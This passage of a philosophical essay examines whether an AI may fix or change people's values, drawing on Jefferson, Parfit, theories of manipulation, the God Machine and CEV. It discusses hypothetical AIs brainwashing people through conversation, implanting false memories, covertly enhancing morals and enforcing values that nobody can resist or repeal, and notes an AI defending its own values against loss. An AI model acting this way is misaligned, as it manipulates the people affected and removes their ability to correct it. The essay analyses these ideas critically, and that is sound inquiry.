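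Like Mill's exception for children, this right would let the AI teach children in the simulation about the physical world. Whatever their parents wished, the AI could also tell the descendants' children about societies in which people choose their own work. But the right would also forbid the AI from giving every child in the simulation such a strong love of forests that none would ever consider staying.

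No upbringing can keep every option open. Starting the violin at four leaves a child less time for other things, but not starting then may rule out ever playing at the highest level. Someone who has learned to compare many ways of life may no longer be able to take up one of them without question, as an Amish child can. The descendants' case raises a further problem, because they rejected individual choice after long study. If the AI insists that their children keep their options open, it imposes a version of that value. The AI can fairly reply that the children remain free to give up freedom when they are older, as their ancestors did, though the parents may think this treats their considered view as just one option among many.

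Feinberg also noticed a puzzle in asking adults to protect the choices a child will later make, since the adults' own decisions help determine what the child will later want. He answered that even very young children have temperaments and leanings, and that parents can respond to these so that the child gradually helps to shape itself. This is a good answer for human children, but a digital mind that an AI designs from scratch has only the leanings the AI gave it. The AI could leave the mind's future open only by designing it to be open.

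### Minds designed to enjoy serving

Some designers might do the opposite and create minds with a single, permanent purpose. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended designing intelligent robots that want to serve people. Such robots would spend their lives doing what they most wanted, so they seem to have as little to complain about as Bob.

Bales argues against creating willing AI servants, and he makes the case as favourable to their designers as he can. His imagined servants have moral status, meaning they matter for their own sake, and are about as intelligent as humans. They enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. They want only to serve. Nobody has brainwashed them, because they have wanted to serve since they first existed.

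He objects that these servants do not govern themselves, because all their aims come from other people's wishes. A servant cooks because a human wants to eat and vacuums because a human wants a clean room. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack autonomy even though, unlike the servant, she has some desires of her own. The servant's origin makes matters worse, because its creators gave it these desires for their own benefit and so treated it as a tool. He might not object to Bob's creator, though, because he suspects that a designer who chooses a mind's goals can still respect its autonomy, if the goals are chosen for that mind's own good and it is free to decide how to pursue them.

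Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that an AI willing to give up its existence for a trivial human wish would lack self-respect. Bales extends this to servants who never have to make such a sacrifice. Their whole lives revolve around masters whose own lives revolve around something else, and he thinks anyone who accepts such an arrangement fails to recognise their own worth.

Bales supports his view with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is hard-working and Beth is not, until the dean hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. They now have much the same character, yet Ann seems to govern herself and Beth does not. He takes this to show that autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their desires.

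If he is right, Carlsmith was wrong to say that two people with the same brains and surroundings must be equally free. But Beth resembles an Alice whom someone has altered in her sleep, because the dean overrode values she already had. Bob had no earlier values to override. The story shows that tampering with an existing person can damage their autonomy, but Bales needs a further argument to show the same for minds that come into existence with their values.

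Bales considers an argument based on Mele's theory, in which creators compel a mind if they implant a desire that it practically can't get rid of. Humans may have a few desires like this, such as the desire for food, but they can drop many others, while the servant can't drop its only desire. On this theory the desire doesn't have to be servile, so an AI that filled the future with minds unable to stop loving freedom would also damage their autonomy. Bales even objects to creating minds that want only to promote the good, which he calls "mere hammers in the hands of morality". If a benevolent AI with fixed values has moral status, it might be such a mind, and its makers might have wronged it.

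Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed a rule that would avoid this: anyone who creates an AI with a moral status like ours should leave it able to question its values and adopt others. They applied the rule to a conscious space probe whose makers design it to want to die studying the sun. An AI that followed the rule could still give digital minds a love of the physical world, because they have to start with some values. But it would have to let them question that love, and accept their choice if some of them preferred the simulation.

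Defenders of servant minds point out that people have bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the dogs. Bales replies that labradors want many things besides fetching, and often want to fetch when their owners would like to stop. He also allows that he may be mistaken, because autonomy might matter only due to something peculiar to human psychology or culture. His argument also relies on theories of autonomy that other philosophers dispute. Even if it succeeds, it provides a strong reason against creating servants, but a stronger reason could outweigh it. An AI facing the loss of everything it values might claim to have such a reason.

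### Binding successors by law

People can also control later generations without choosing their values, by leaving them rules. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to do this. He thought it obvious that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and enjoy what it produces, and that the dead have no rights over it. He argued that if a man's debts could bind later occupants of his land indefinitely, he could consume several generations' income in advance. In his view, generations owe each other no more obedience than independent nations do.

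He then used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality figures to work out how long a law could last. He calculated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead, so he thought every debt, law and constitution should expire. Enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". Jefferson did not think the power to repeal old laws was enough, because factions, bribery and unfair representation often prevent a majority from getting its way.

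Digital minds would upset this calculation, because if the people who made a law never died, its term would never end, even after newcomers outnumbered them a thousand to one. Laws could instead expire once most living minds had had no say in them. But if digital minds could copy themselves quickly, that might happen within a week, and whoever copied themselves fastest could decide which laws survived.

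Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but hard to put into practice. A government that expired on a fixed date would lose the respect that comes with age and encourage factions, and its end might leave the country with no government at all. If property rights lapsed too, property would lose value as the date approached and people might fight over it. He also thought the principle overlooked what the living owe for the roads, buildings and institutions they inherit along with the bare land. A debt taken on to repel an invader benefits later generations, so it is fair for them to help repay it, as long as they do not owe more than they received.

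Madison added that people can consent to old laws tacitly, and that others may infer this consent where nobody openly dissents. He doubted that even majority rule could be legitimate without tacit consent, because every young person would otherwise have to agree to it on coming of age. He still admired the principle because it could discourage the living from placing unjust burdens on their successors.

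An AI that had ended war and disease could use part of this reply, since later people would benefit enormously and might owe something in return. But it is hard to see why they would owe it control over their values. Appealing to tacit consent would help the AI even less, because silence suggests consent only if people could have objected. If the AI had raised every child to agree with it, the AI itself would have caused the lack of dissent.

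Thomas Paine took up the same dispute in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had appealed to the English Parliament's promise, after the revolution of 1688, to submit itself and its posterity to the monarchy for ever. Paine considered "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent kind of tyranny. He objected to rules that successors have no power to undo, but he did not want all laws to expire after a fixed term. He thought an old law draws its force from the consent of the living, who could repeal it and have not done so.

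Many constitutions contain rules that are very hard to change, and their defenders argue that these rules protect later generations. Without secure elections and free speech, the first group to win power could prevent anyone from ever voting it out. Germany's Basic Law, written after Nazi rule, forbids any amendment that would abolish the principle of democracy or the protection of human dignity. People often compare such rules to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, but Ulysses bound only himself, while a constitution also binds people who never agreed to it. The rules are easier to defend as limits on each generation's power over the next. For example, a rule that stopped voters in 1990 from abolishing elections would have preserved the vote for people who came of age in 2020.

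Jefferson himself wanted a rule of this kind. He suggested that the new French constitution forbid the nation from taking on debts lasting more than 19 years. By his own principle, that constitution would also expire after 19 years, and the next generation could then burden its successors as it liked. To protect every generation, the rule would have to last longer than he thought any rule should.

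### How an AI enforcer differs from a constitution

Constitutions last because living people continue to apply them, and those people can change them. Even Germany's Basic Law says it will cease to apply when Germans freely adopt another constitution. An AI with fixed values would accept a replacement only if the replacement met its own standard.

People can also change a constitution by reading it differently. In 1896, the US Supreme Court ruled that separate railway carriages for black and white passengers did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In 1954, it ruled that separate public schools did. The wording of the guarantee was the same, but the judges and society had changed. In a scenario from *AGI and Lock-in*, an AI could consult a stored copy of a founder's mind, so it would not need new judges. It could stop later people from weakening a good rule, but it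 could also stop them from reinterpreting a bad one for the better.

Finally, people can refuse to obey. Before the American Civil War, federal law made it a crime to help enslaved people escape, but some northern juries refused to convict people who did. Millions of Americans kept drinking during Prohibition, and the country repealed the ban after 13 years. Refusal gives the living some power over old laws even when repeal is blocked, as Jefferson feared it would be. An AI that did its own policing would not depend on juries or soldiers, so widespread refusal would not stop it.

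People's ability to refuse also matters to Madison's defence of old laws. When people follow a constitution that they could defy or replace, their obedience is some evidence that they accept it, whereas obedience to an AI that nobody can resist is not. The AI could restore some of obedience's value as evidence by enforcing only a few protective rules and letting people vote on the rest. It could keep the murder-lovers' children safe, teach them what their parents believe and why others disagreed, and give them a vote on its rules when they grew up. But it would have to decide in advance what to do if they voted to allow murder.

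## Changing the memories and beliefs of existing minds

An AI that feared such a vote could make the voters forget why they wanted to allow murder, or give them a belief that turned them against it. Unlike newborn children, these people already have values, which the AI would be overriding. Its best excuse might be that they had once asked for this. Before the Dark Lords came, almost anyone would have signed a request to be changed back if they ever started to love murder. Whether the request still counts depends on how much authority people have over what they later become.

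### Binding a later self

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a case that Parfit (1984) retold in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is "only his corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

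Parfit thought that she might reasonably feel bound to refuse. This is odd, because someone who receives a promise can normally waive it. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging, but that is because addiction impairs his judgement, and the husband's judgement isn't impaired. The husband did tell her in advance to ignore him, but that doesn't explain why she would be bound either. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concluded that the wife can think herself bound only if she believes she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

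This draws on Parfit's view of what a person's survival involves. Memories, intentions and character traits connect a person at one time with the same person at another, and these connections can be many or few. When most of them are gone, Parfit thought it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide one country's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. He also applied the idea to punishment, using the example of a ninety-year-old man who has rightly won the Nobel Peace Prize and confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit suggested that so little may connect the man with his younger self that he no longer deserves to suffer for it.

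Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objected that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the inheritance is his, and the young man had no right to sign it away. Parfit himself found it plausible that people can commit only their present selves. Beck also pointed out that the wife has aged by some twenty years. If her husband has become a new self, she probably has too, in which case she never made the promise and perhaps isn't even his wife. If they have changed less than that, the husband is still partly the man who received the promise and keeps some power to waive it.

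An AI with fixed values avoids half of this difficulty. It would care about the same things after twenty years, so it could keep a promise long after any wife had become someone else. But that makes Beck's other point more pressing, because the later self would face an enforcer that would never relent. The wife also does much less than the AI would. She withholds her consent, so her husband loses his land, but he can still think what he likes about socialism. Parfit's story therefore supports, at most, blocking what the later self does. Anyone who accepts that the husband became a different self has a further reason to stop there, because if losing his ideals was like a death for the young man, changing him back would be like a death for the older one.

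The murder-lovers' old request is stronger than the Russian's in one respect, because what the Dark Lords did looks more like the smoker's addiction than the ordinary cooling of youthful ideals. The AI can therefore say that the murder-lovers' judgement is clouded. But it needs some evidence of this besides their love of murder, or it will conclude that anyone who disagrees with it has clouded judgement. The descendants who gave up freedom are more like the general. Some of them may have valued freedom before the debates, and may even have asked the AI to protect it, but they were thinking clearly when they changed their minds, so their later order should stand.

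The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks the earlier self's values should count but not decide the matter alone. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate about his book of the same name, he describes deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent often changes what people value. Emigration can also change people's values, which tend to move towards those of the society around them. He proposes that someone facing such a choice should think of themselves as a group of selves, one of whom is in charge for now. The present self owes something to future selves, who will live with the result, and to past selves if it benefits from their sacrifices. It may be allowed to give its own values slightly more weight. Pettigrew admits that this leaves the exact weights open.

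An invented example shows how open. Suppose that Vera, at 20, asks an AI to keep her in medicine, and at 40 wants to give it up for painting. Her earlier self rates staying at 10 and leaving at 0, and her present self rates staying at 2 and leaving at 8. If the earlier ratings get a weight of *w* and the present ones get 1 − *w*, staying comes out ahead when

10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 8(1 − *w*),

which is true whenever *w* is above 0.375. A weight of 0.45 would keep Vera at the hospital and a weight of 0.3 would let her go. Both favour the present self, and nothing in Pettigrew's proposal chooses between them.

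The sum also leaves out Vera's future selves, and an AI able to rewrite her could decide what they are like. If it made her love medicine again, her future selves would be contented doctors for decades and would approve of the change, just as the programmer in Yudkowsky's example ended up delighted with his iron. Pettigrew wrote for people deciding about their own lives, and his method gives little guidance to an outsider who can choose which future selves will exist and be counted.

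### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is usually a fair way to change people's values and manipulation usually isn't, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. He might make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his alternative, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" to mean something more drastic, reprogramming all or most of another person's mind, as the Dark Lords did. An AI might never need to reprogram anyone if the everyday tactics worked well enough.

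Many writers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, but a guilt trip doesn't, because the person has to think about what was said before feeling guilty. Some writers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits misdirection but not nagging, since nagging is obvious. Others count all non-rational influence as manipulation, but they have to explain why it isn't manipulative to show smokers what smoking does to their bodies, or to dress well for a job interview.

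On a rival account, manipulation is tricking someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does when he leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. But peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not involve anything false. They fit better with a third account, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as when a doctor lets a patient see how upset she will be if he refuses a drug. This account leaves out pure misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone. Robert Noggle has tried to cover both trickery and pressure by saying that each induces a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a weak-willed choice. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will fit all cases of manipulation.

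Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether manipulators must induce states of mind that they themselves regard as faulty, or states that are in fact faulty. If what matters is the manipulator's opinion, an AI that sincerely considers the love of freedom correct would not be tricking the descendants, even if it gave them that love with a drug in their coffee. If what matters is whether the states are in fact faulty, someone has to know how valuable freedom is, which is itself in dispute. The AI could avoid this problem by asking whether its method would work just as well for a bad cause, as the drug would but a good argument, one hopes, would not. Claudia Mills made a similar point about manipulators, for whom a bad reason can work as well as a good one.

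Whatever an AI says will influence people one way or another, but that may not excuse it for influencing them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. In its example, a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview is bound to bump into other passengers, but that does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door.

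Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, Irving may manipulate her into revealing where it is, though many would add that he should use an honest method if he has one. That condition makes it hard for the AI to justify manipulation in the same way, because it can usually stop killings without altering anyone's mind.

Argument, education and therapy also change minds, and each can become manipulation. Someone who argues offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject. A small child can't examine much, so a teacher relies on habit, praise and example. This counts as education partly because the child becomes better able to question the teacher. Therapists may use methods that rely little on reasons, such as gradually getting a patient used to spiders, but the patient has asked for help and can stop coming. The AI that opens philosophy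 classes for would-be killers might be doing any of these things. The classes would be harder to defend if the students could not leave, or if they worked only as long as nobody explained their purpose.

### A pleasant conversation

In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) worried that a capable enough AI might be able to brainwash people through a pleasant ten-minute conversation. Hardly anyone sees anything wrong with having such a conversation with someone they disagree with, but most people object to brainwashing that would make people obedient and willing to betray all their former ideals. No human can replace most people's goals in ten minutes, but people have fallen in love in less time, and nobody knows how hard it would be to go further. In experiments, AI systems have shifted people's opinions, but by far less than this.

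Armstrong concluded that an AI can't rely on the preferences people state or reveal. People say that a ten-minute talk is fine, but they have only ever talked with people who couldn't fundamentally change them, so their permission may not extend to an AI that could.

His example is also hard to classify under the definitions of manipulation. The AI might say only true things, put no pressure on the listener, and even announce what it hoped to achieve. Its influence still seems wrong because it could have led the same listener to the opposite conclusion just as easily. If so, using words instead of surgery isn't enough to make an AI's influence acceptable. The AI would also have to hold back some of its skill, or let the listener bring an adviser at least as clever as itself.

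### Conditions for a legitimate change

Several conditions might distinguish the changes that give new values authority, but none works in every case. The most obvious is prior agreement. Yet people can also agree to things that change them for the worse. Armstrong's listener agreed to talk, and a lonely recruit may agree to a cult's retreat knowing that everyone comes back devoted to its leader. And many good changes happen without prior agreement. A man who never wanted a dog may become devoted to the one his daughter brings home.

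Approval afterwards is no more reliable. The murder-lovers approve of what happened to them, and someone who loses his religion through honest study may regret that study for the rest of his life.

A stricter requirement is that the change come about through reasons. But a persuader could meet it by mentioning only the true facts that favour one side. It would also rule out some acceptable changes. A teenager might come to love forests after sleeping in one for a week, without hearing any reasons to love them.

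We could judge a change by whether it would survive the person's learning how it happened, but this test seems too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. It rules out a persuader whose victims feel cheated once they hear the other side. But the Dark Lords would pass, since they could publish a full account of their methods and the murder-lovers would be grateful for it. And a woman who dropped her prejudices mainly to please her new neighbours might hold her new views less firmly if she realised this, though few would call the change illegitimate.

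Being able to change again later also seems important, but it is neither enough to make a change fair nor always necessary. An AI that switched off a mother's love for her son for a month would wrong her, even if it then switched that love back on. Learning what happens in a slaughterhouse is a fair way to change one's mind about meat, even though nobody can quite unlearn it.

So these conditions work better as evidence for or against a change than as tests it must pass. The murder-lovers never agreed, heard no reasons and can't be argued out of their new values, which is a good deal of evidence against the change despite their gratitude. The descendants do well on almost every condition. They chose to hold the debates, heard both sides, know how they came to their view and still approve of it. The main doubt is whether their children will be able to reconsider.

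### Useful falsehoods

An AI that wanted to leave people's values alone could try to change their behaviour by changing their beliefs or memories instead. Suppose it convinced the murder-lovers that the dead suffer for ever, and out of kindness they stopped killing. Their values would be intact, but they would draw other conclusions from the false belief. They might keep the dying alive in agony to spare them something worse. They would also look for evidence, so the AI would have to keep lying to protect the first lie, and nothing else it told them would deserve their trust.

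The AI can instill even a true belief in the wrong way. If it wrote accurate history directly into the descendants' brains, they would know the facts without knowing how anyone had discovered them, and they could not tell those facts from falsehoods implanted the same way. Showing them the archives would take longer but would leave them able to disagree.

Unlike beliefs about history, memories are often impossible for anyone else to check. Imagine that the AI gives a murder-lover called Anton the memory of a brother who was murdered. Anton grieves, comes to hate murder and lives a gentle and contented life. *The normativity of memory modification* (Liao and Sandberg, 2008) discusses five concerns about such technology: truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. Anton's case raises them all. He had no brother, so he grieves for someone who never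 existed. He is wrong about why he hates murder. He may turn down a job or leave a city because of a death that the AI invented, and he may feel obliged to tend an empty grave. Anton has no complaint and is better off by most measures, but the AI has left him mistaken about his own past and his reasons for acting as he does.

The unreliability of memory is a poor defence for deliberately altering it. People often invent parts of their past without help, but as the example of the man in the subway car shows, these accidental mistakes do not entitle anyone to cause more on purpose.

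Erasing a memory differs from inventing one because it adds nothing false, though the person may later guess wrongly about what is missing. Dampening is milder still, because the person remembers what happened but suffers less from it. Even dampening can be wrong. A driver who killed a child through carelessness may want to be rid of his guilt, though he ought to feel some. A witness may owe it to a victim to remember an attack clearly until the trial. Liao and Sandberg would leave the decision to the individuals who use the technology, as long as they do not harm others, or themselves in certain ways, and have no prima facie duty to keep the memory. This position gives an AI no authority over anyone else's memories.

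People also rely on one another to keep their life stories accurate. Zawadzki (2023) argues in *The Ethics of Memory Modification* that changing a person's memories without regard to her social life could leave her unable to build and maintain an identity. Anton's mother knows that she had only one son. To protect his altered memory from contradiction, the AI would have to edit hers too, and then the neighbours' memories and the school records. To erase the descendants' debates, it would have to alter the memories of a whole people and everything they had written down.

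### Moral traits and identity

A change in values may threaten a person's identity even more than a change in memories. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols ran five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most essential to a person's identity. They asked, for example, how much a man would still be himself after losing a particular mental faculty. Participants judged moral traits most essential. Memories mattered a fair amount, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, while perception and basic thinking skills mattered little more than physical traits.

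Parfit had made a similar point about punishment, remarking that changes of character seem more relevant to what people deserve than loss of memory. The experiments suggest that most people would see rewriting someone's moral values as an especially deep intrusion. But they measured opinions about identity, which can't show whether a person literally survives. People who say that a friend has become a different person don't seem to mean it literally, since they still expect him to repay a loan.

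The results also don't favour a person's present values over earlier ones. If moral traits make people who they are, the Dark Lords took much of what made their victims who they were, and an AI that reversed the tampering might restore it. But the descendants changed their values through their own thinking, so erasing those values would do to them roughly what the Dark Lords did to their victims.

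### The God Machine

The most careful defence of altering people's minds concerns their intentions. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer that could change people's decisions to stop them from doing terrible things. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that it monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It acts only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, and makes that person change their mind or forget about it. It ignores petty theft, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and can be justified only by preventing a greater evil. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever. They want to know whether people's horror at the idea is justified.

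The God Machine comes close to blocking actions from inside the mind, because a would-be killer might keep his hatred and lose only his decision to act on it. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the same distinction, noting that interventions that restrict only what people can do may leave immoral motives in place and so, on some definitions, are not moral enhancements.

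The bioethicist John Harris called the machine horrific and compared living under it to slavery. He had already argued against moral enhancement by drugs and similar means, quoting God's claim in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that both autonomy and virtue require the freedom to fall. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* offers one answer, which is that people may have the capacity to be good and still need help using it, because temptation so often gets in the way.

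Harris also compared people under this kind of control to someone who isn't free to leave a room, though she doesn't know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu accept that she can't leave, but reply that if she stays because she likes it there, she stays freely. They say the same of people who never decide to torture anyone, since the machine plays no part in their choices. They add that laws restrict freedom too, and nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. They concede that people can break laws but could not defy the machine, but they think the acts it would prevent are horrific enough to justify this loss of freedom. Harris also feared that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's abuse of their small daughter and asks why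 anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

The locked room is a good comparison for people who never try the door, but the murder-lovers would try it every day. They would keep deciding to kill and then lose the decision each time, without knowing why they never carried out their plans. A murder-lover who let someone live would not know whether the choice was his. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises a related difficulty, that people could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts.

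The machine also might not stop the murder-lovers. Persson and Savulescu want its blacklist to always include killing and torturing "innocent and non-consenting people", but the murder-lovers' victims consent.

The permanence of the blacklist is a bigger problem. An elected assembly could review the borderline cases, but if its members were about to take murder off the list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and cite Hitler's rise in 1933. But the people who write the list make mistakes too. If slaveholders had put helping slaves escape on the list, members of a later assembly who wanted to remove it might not even have remembered wanting to.

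### Covert moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu also defend moral bioenhancement, which uses drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen motives such as sympathy. They argue that this would not replace moral reasoning, because people would feel more sympathy when they had reason to feel it. Harris described the space between knowing the good and doing it as "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they answer him with a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, enhancement can lead them to do what they think good more often without making them less free. If people are free only when causes don't fully determine their choices, free people will sometimes act badly despite the treatment, so it can't take their freedom away.

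This argument concerns people who know what is good and fail to do it. The murder-lovers already do what they think is good, and stronger sympathy might only make them more considerate in how they kill. The AI would have to change what they think is good to turn them against murder, and the dilemma does not justify that. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objected that calling such changes moral enhancement assumes a contested account of what it is to act morally. The objection has little force for the murder-lovers, because hardly anyone outside the Dark Lords' reach would dispute that murder is bad. It is much more serious for the descendants, because they dispute the place of freedom in a good life.

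Parker Crutchfield took the defence of enhancement further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019). He argued that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is better for people not to know that they are receiving it. He treated a compulsory programme as a matter of public health and argued that, by the standards of public health ethics, a secret programme would promote liberty, equality, utility and autonomy better than an open one. Part of the appeal is that people cannot refuse a programme they don't know about, so nobody has to be threatened or punished for refusing.

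But secrecy would also keep people from finding out that the treatment had gone wrong. Patients who fall ill from a vaccine can complain about it because they know they had it. If a secret drug made a whole population too trusting, nobody would know what to complain about, and the AI might take their trust as a sign of success. Harris's appeal to freedom is more persuasive here than in the argument about torture, because the freedom to torture is worth very little, while people need the freedom to reject the AI's idea of goodness in case it is mistaken.

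### Four cases

The arguments so far lead to different conclusions when applied to particular people. Suppose a woman who survived a fire asks a clinic to dampen her memory of it. Suppose also that a hacker altered a man's brain last night so that he despises his daughter. He feels well and refuses treatment, but his doctors can reverse the change. The other two cases are the murder-lovers and the descendants.

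| Case | Do they want the change? | What caused their present state? | Did they hold the restored values before? | What else could be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire survivor | Yes | An accident | Her values do not change | Ordinary therapy |
| Altered father | No | Tampering last night | Yes, until yesterday | Waiting |
| Murder-lovers | No | Tampering, perhaps years ago | Yes | Restraint |
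| Descendants | No | Their own reflection | Some of them did | Argument |

The survivor's consent is enough to justify the treatment unless she has a duty to remember, for instance because the police suspect arson and need her evidence. She chose its aim, knows what the clinic is doing and will still know that there was a fire.

The father's refusal deserves some attention, but it is only a few hours old. Nearly all his memories, friendships and plans are still those of a man who loved his daughter, so even someone who believes in successive selves would find it hard to say that a new self has replaced him. Pettigrew would also count the sacrifices the father made for her before the change. If the doctors wait, he may say things to her he can never take back. They have good reason to reverse the change and then tell him everything.

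The murder-lovers have the same kind of history, which is the best argument for treating them the same way. That argument weakens as time passes. After twenty years they will have married, made friends and brought up children as people who love murder. Restoring them would leave them knowing whom they had killed, and a kind AI would then be tempted to erase that knowledge as well. The danger they pose is a reason to restrain them, but the AI can do that without changing their minds. The remaining reasons to rewrite them are their misery under restraint and any request for restoration they made before the Dark Lords altered them. These may be enough for those who left a clear request and were altered recently. The AI should offer the others the cure openly and let them refuse it.

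None of these reasons applies to the descendants. Nobody tampered with them, and they are neither confused nor asking for help. The AI may still think they have made a mistake, and it can tell them why. If they listen and remain unconvinced, erasing their memory of the debates would destroy the arguments that had persuaded them without correcting the mistake. The AI would also lose its best chance of finding out if it was the one who was mistaken.

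## Fixing a process of reflection instead of present values

An AI's makers could try to avoid such mistakes by giving it a procedure for working out what people would want after much more thought, instead of giving it their present values. The AI would then act on the answer. CEV, which McCabe raised in connection with the murder-lovers, is the best-known procedure of this kind.

### How CEV would work

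Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his choice without getting him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew more, and "extrapolation" for working out what that choice would be.

An extrapolation has to correct more than ignorance. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he wants to protect people. An AI that could read his mind would see that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because the plan would horrify the person Fred wishes to be. It would also model how people influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

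Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how much to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the answer about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to accept some others, and the most distant ones would make no sense to him.

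The AI then looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If people's distant future selves might treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Where wishes do not cohere, the AI leaves the choice open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, expects nearly everyone to agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but expects no such agreement about pizza toppings.

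Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting process. Its first task would be to find out what humanity would want to run in its place, which might be a better version of CEV, a constitution or nothing at all. The programmers' first version would only have to be good enough to find a better one. While writing the paper, he decided that even his rules about coherence should not bind later versions. A rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise.

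He also wanted to leave room for moral growth. He wondered whether present customs such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school would one day horrify people as racial segregation does now. CEV would try to foresee that horror and act on it early, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from deciding humanity's future, so he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's wishes rather than write in their own values, and he thought he should do the same. He therefore refused to write in a bill of rights, and guessed that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Yet he expected CEV's successor to contain one, which might fix some values permanently by binding every later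 system even if humanity changed its mind.

In the 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that he personally hoped a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He would not program the AI to do this, because that would impose his own preference on everyone else. An AI that withdrew could no longer override anyone, but the rules it left behind might, because the descendants could not vote to repeal a rule that works like gravity, as they could an ordinary law.

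Hanson replied in the comments that wanting an AI to obey the outcome of such a process is still one person's wish, and that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who shares out a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, even though both act on their own values. This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it assumes that everyone knows who should get a share.

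### Whose minds count?

Arbital proposes to extrapolate only the values of people alive when the AI starts. Its main argument for leaving out animals, the dead and other intelligent species is that the living can correct the omission. If they would decide on reflection to include animals, the AI will include them, but including them from the start might be a mistake that nobody could undo. Living people can also protest or withdraw their support, so rivals might accept "everyone alive" as the boundary. Babies and isolated tribes count even though they have no power over the project, partly because they will have to live with the result.

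People not yet born will also have to live with the result, but the AI has no minds of theirs to extrapolate. It can't consult them first, because who they are will depend on what it does. They have to rely on the living to care about them. A commenter on the entry listed several rival ways to share out influence, including equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, weight according to present power, and weight for future generations, and saw no reason for people to settle on any one of them. Equal weight for the living would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

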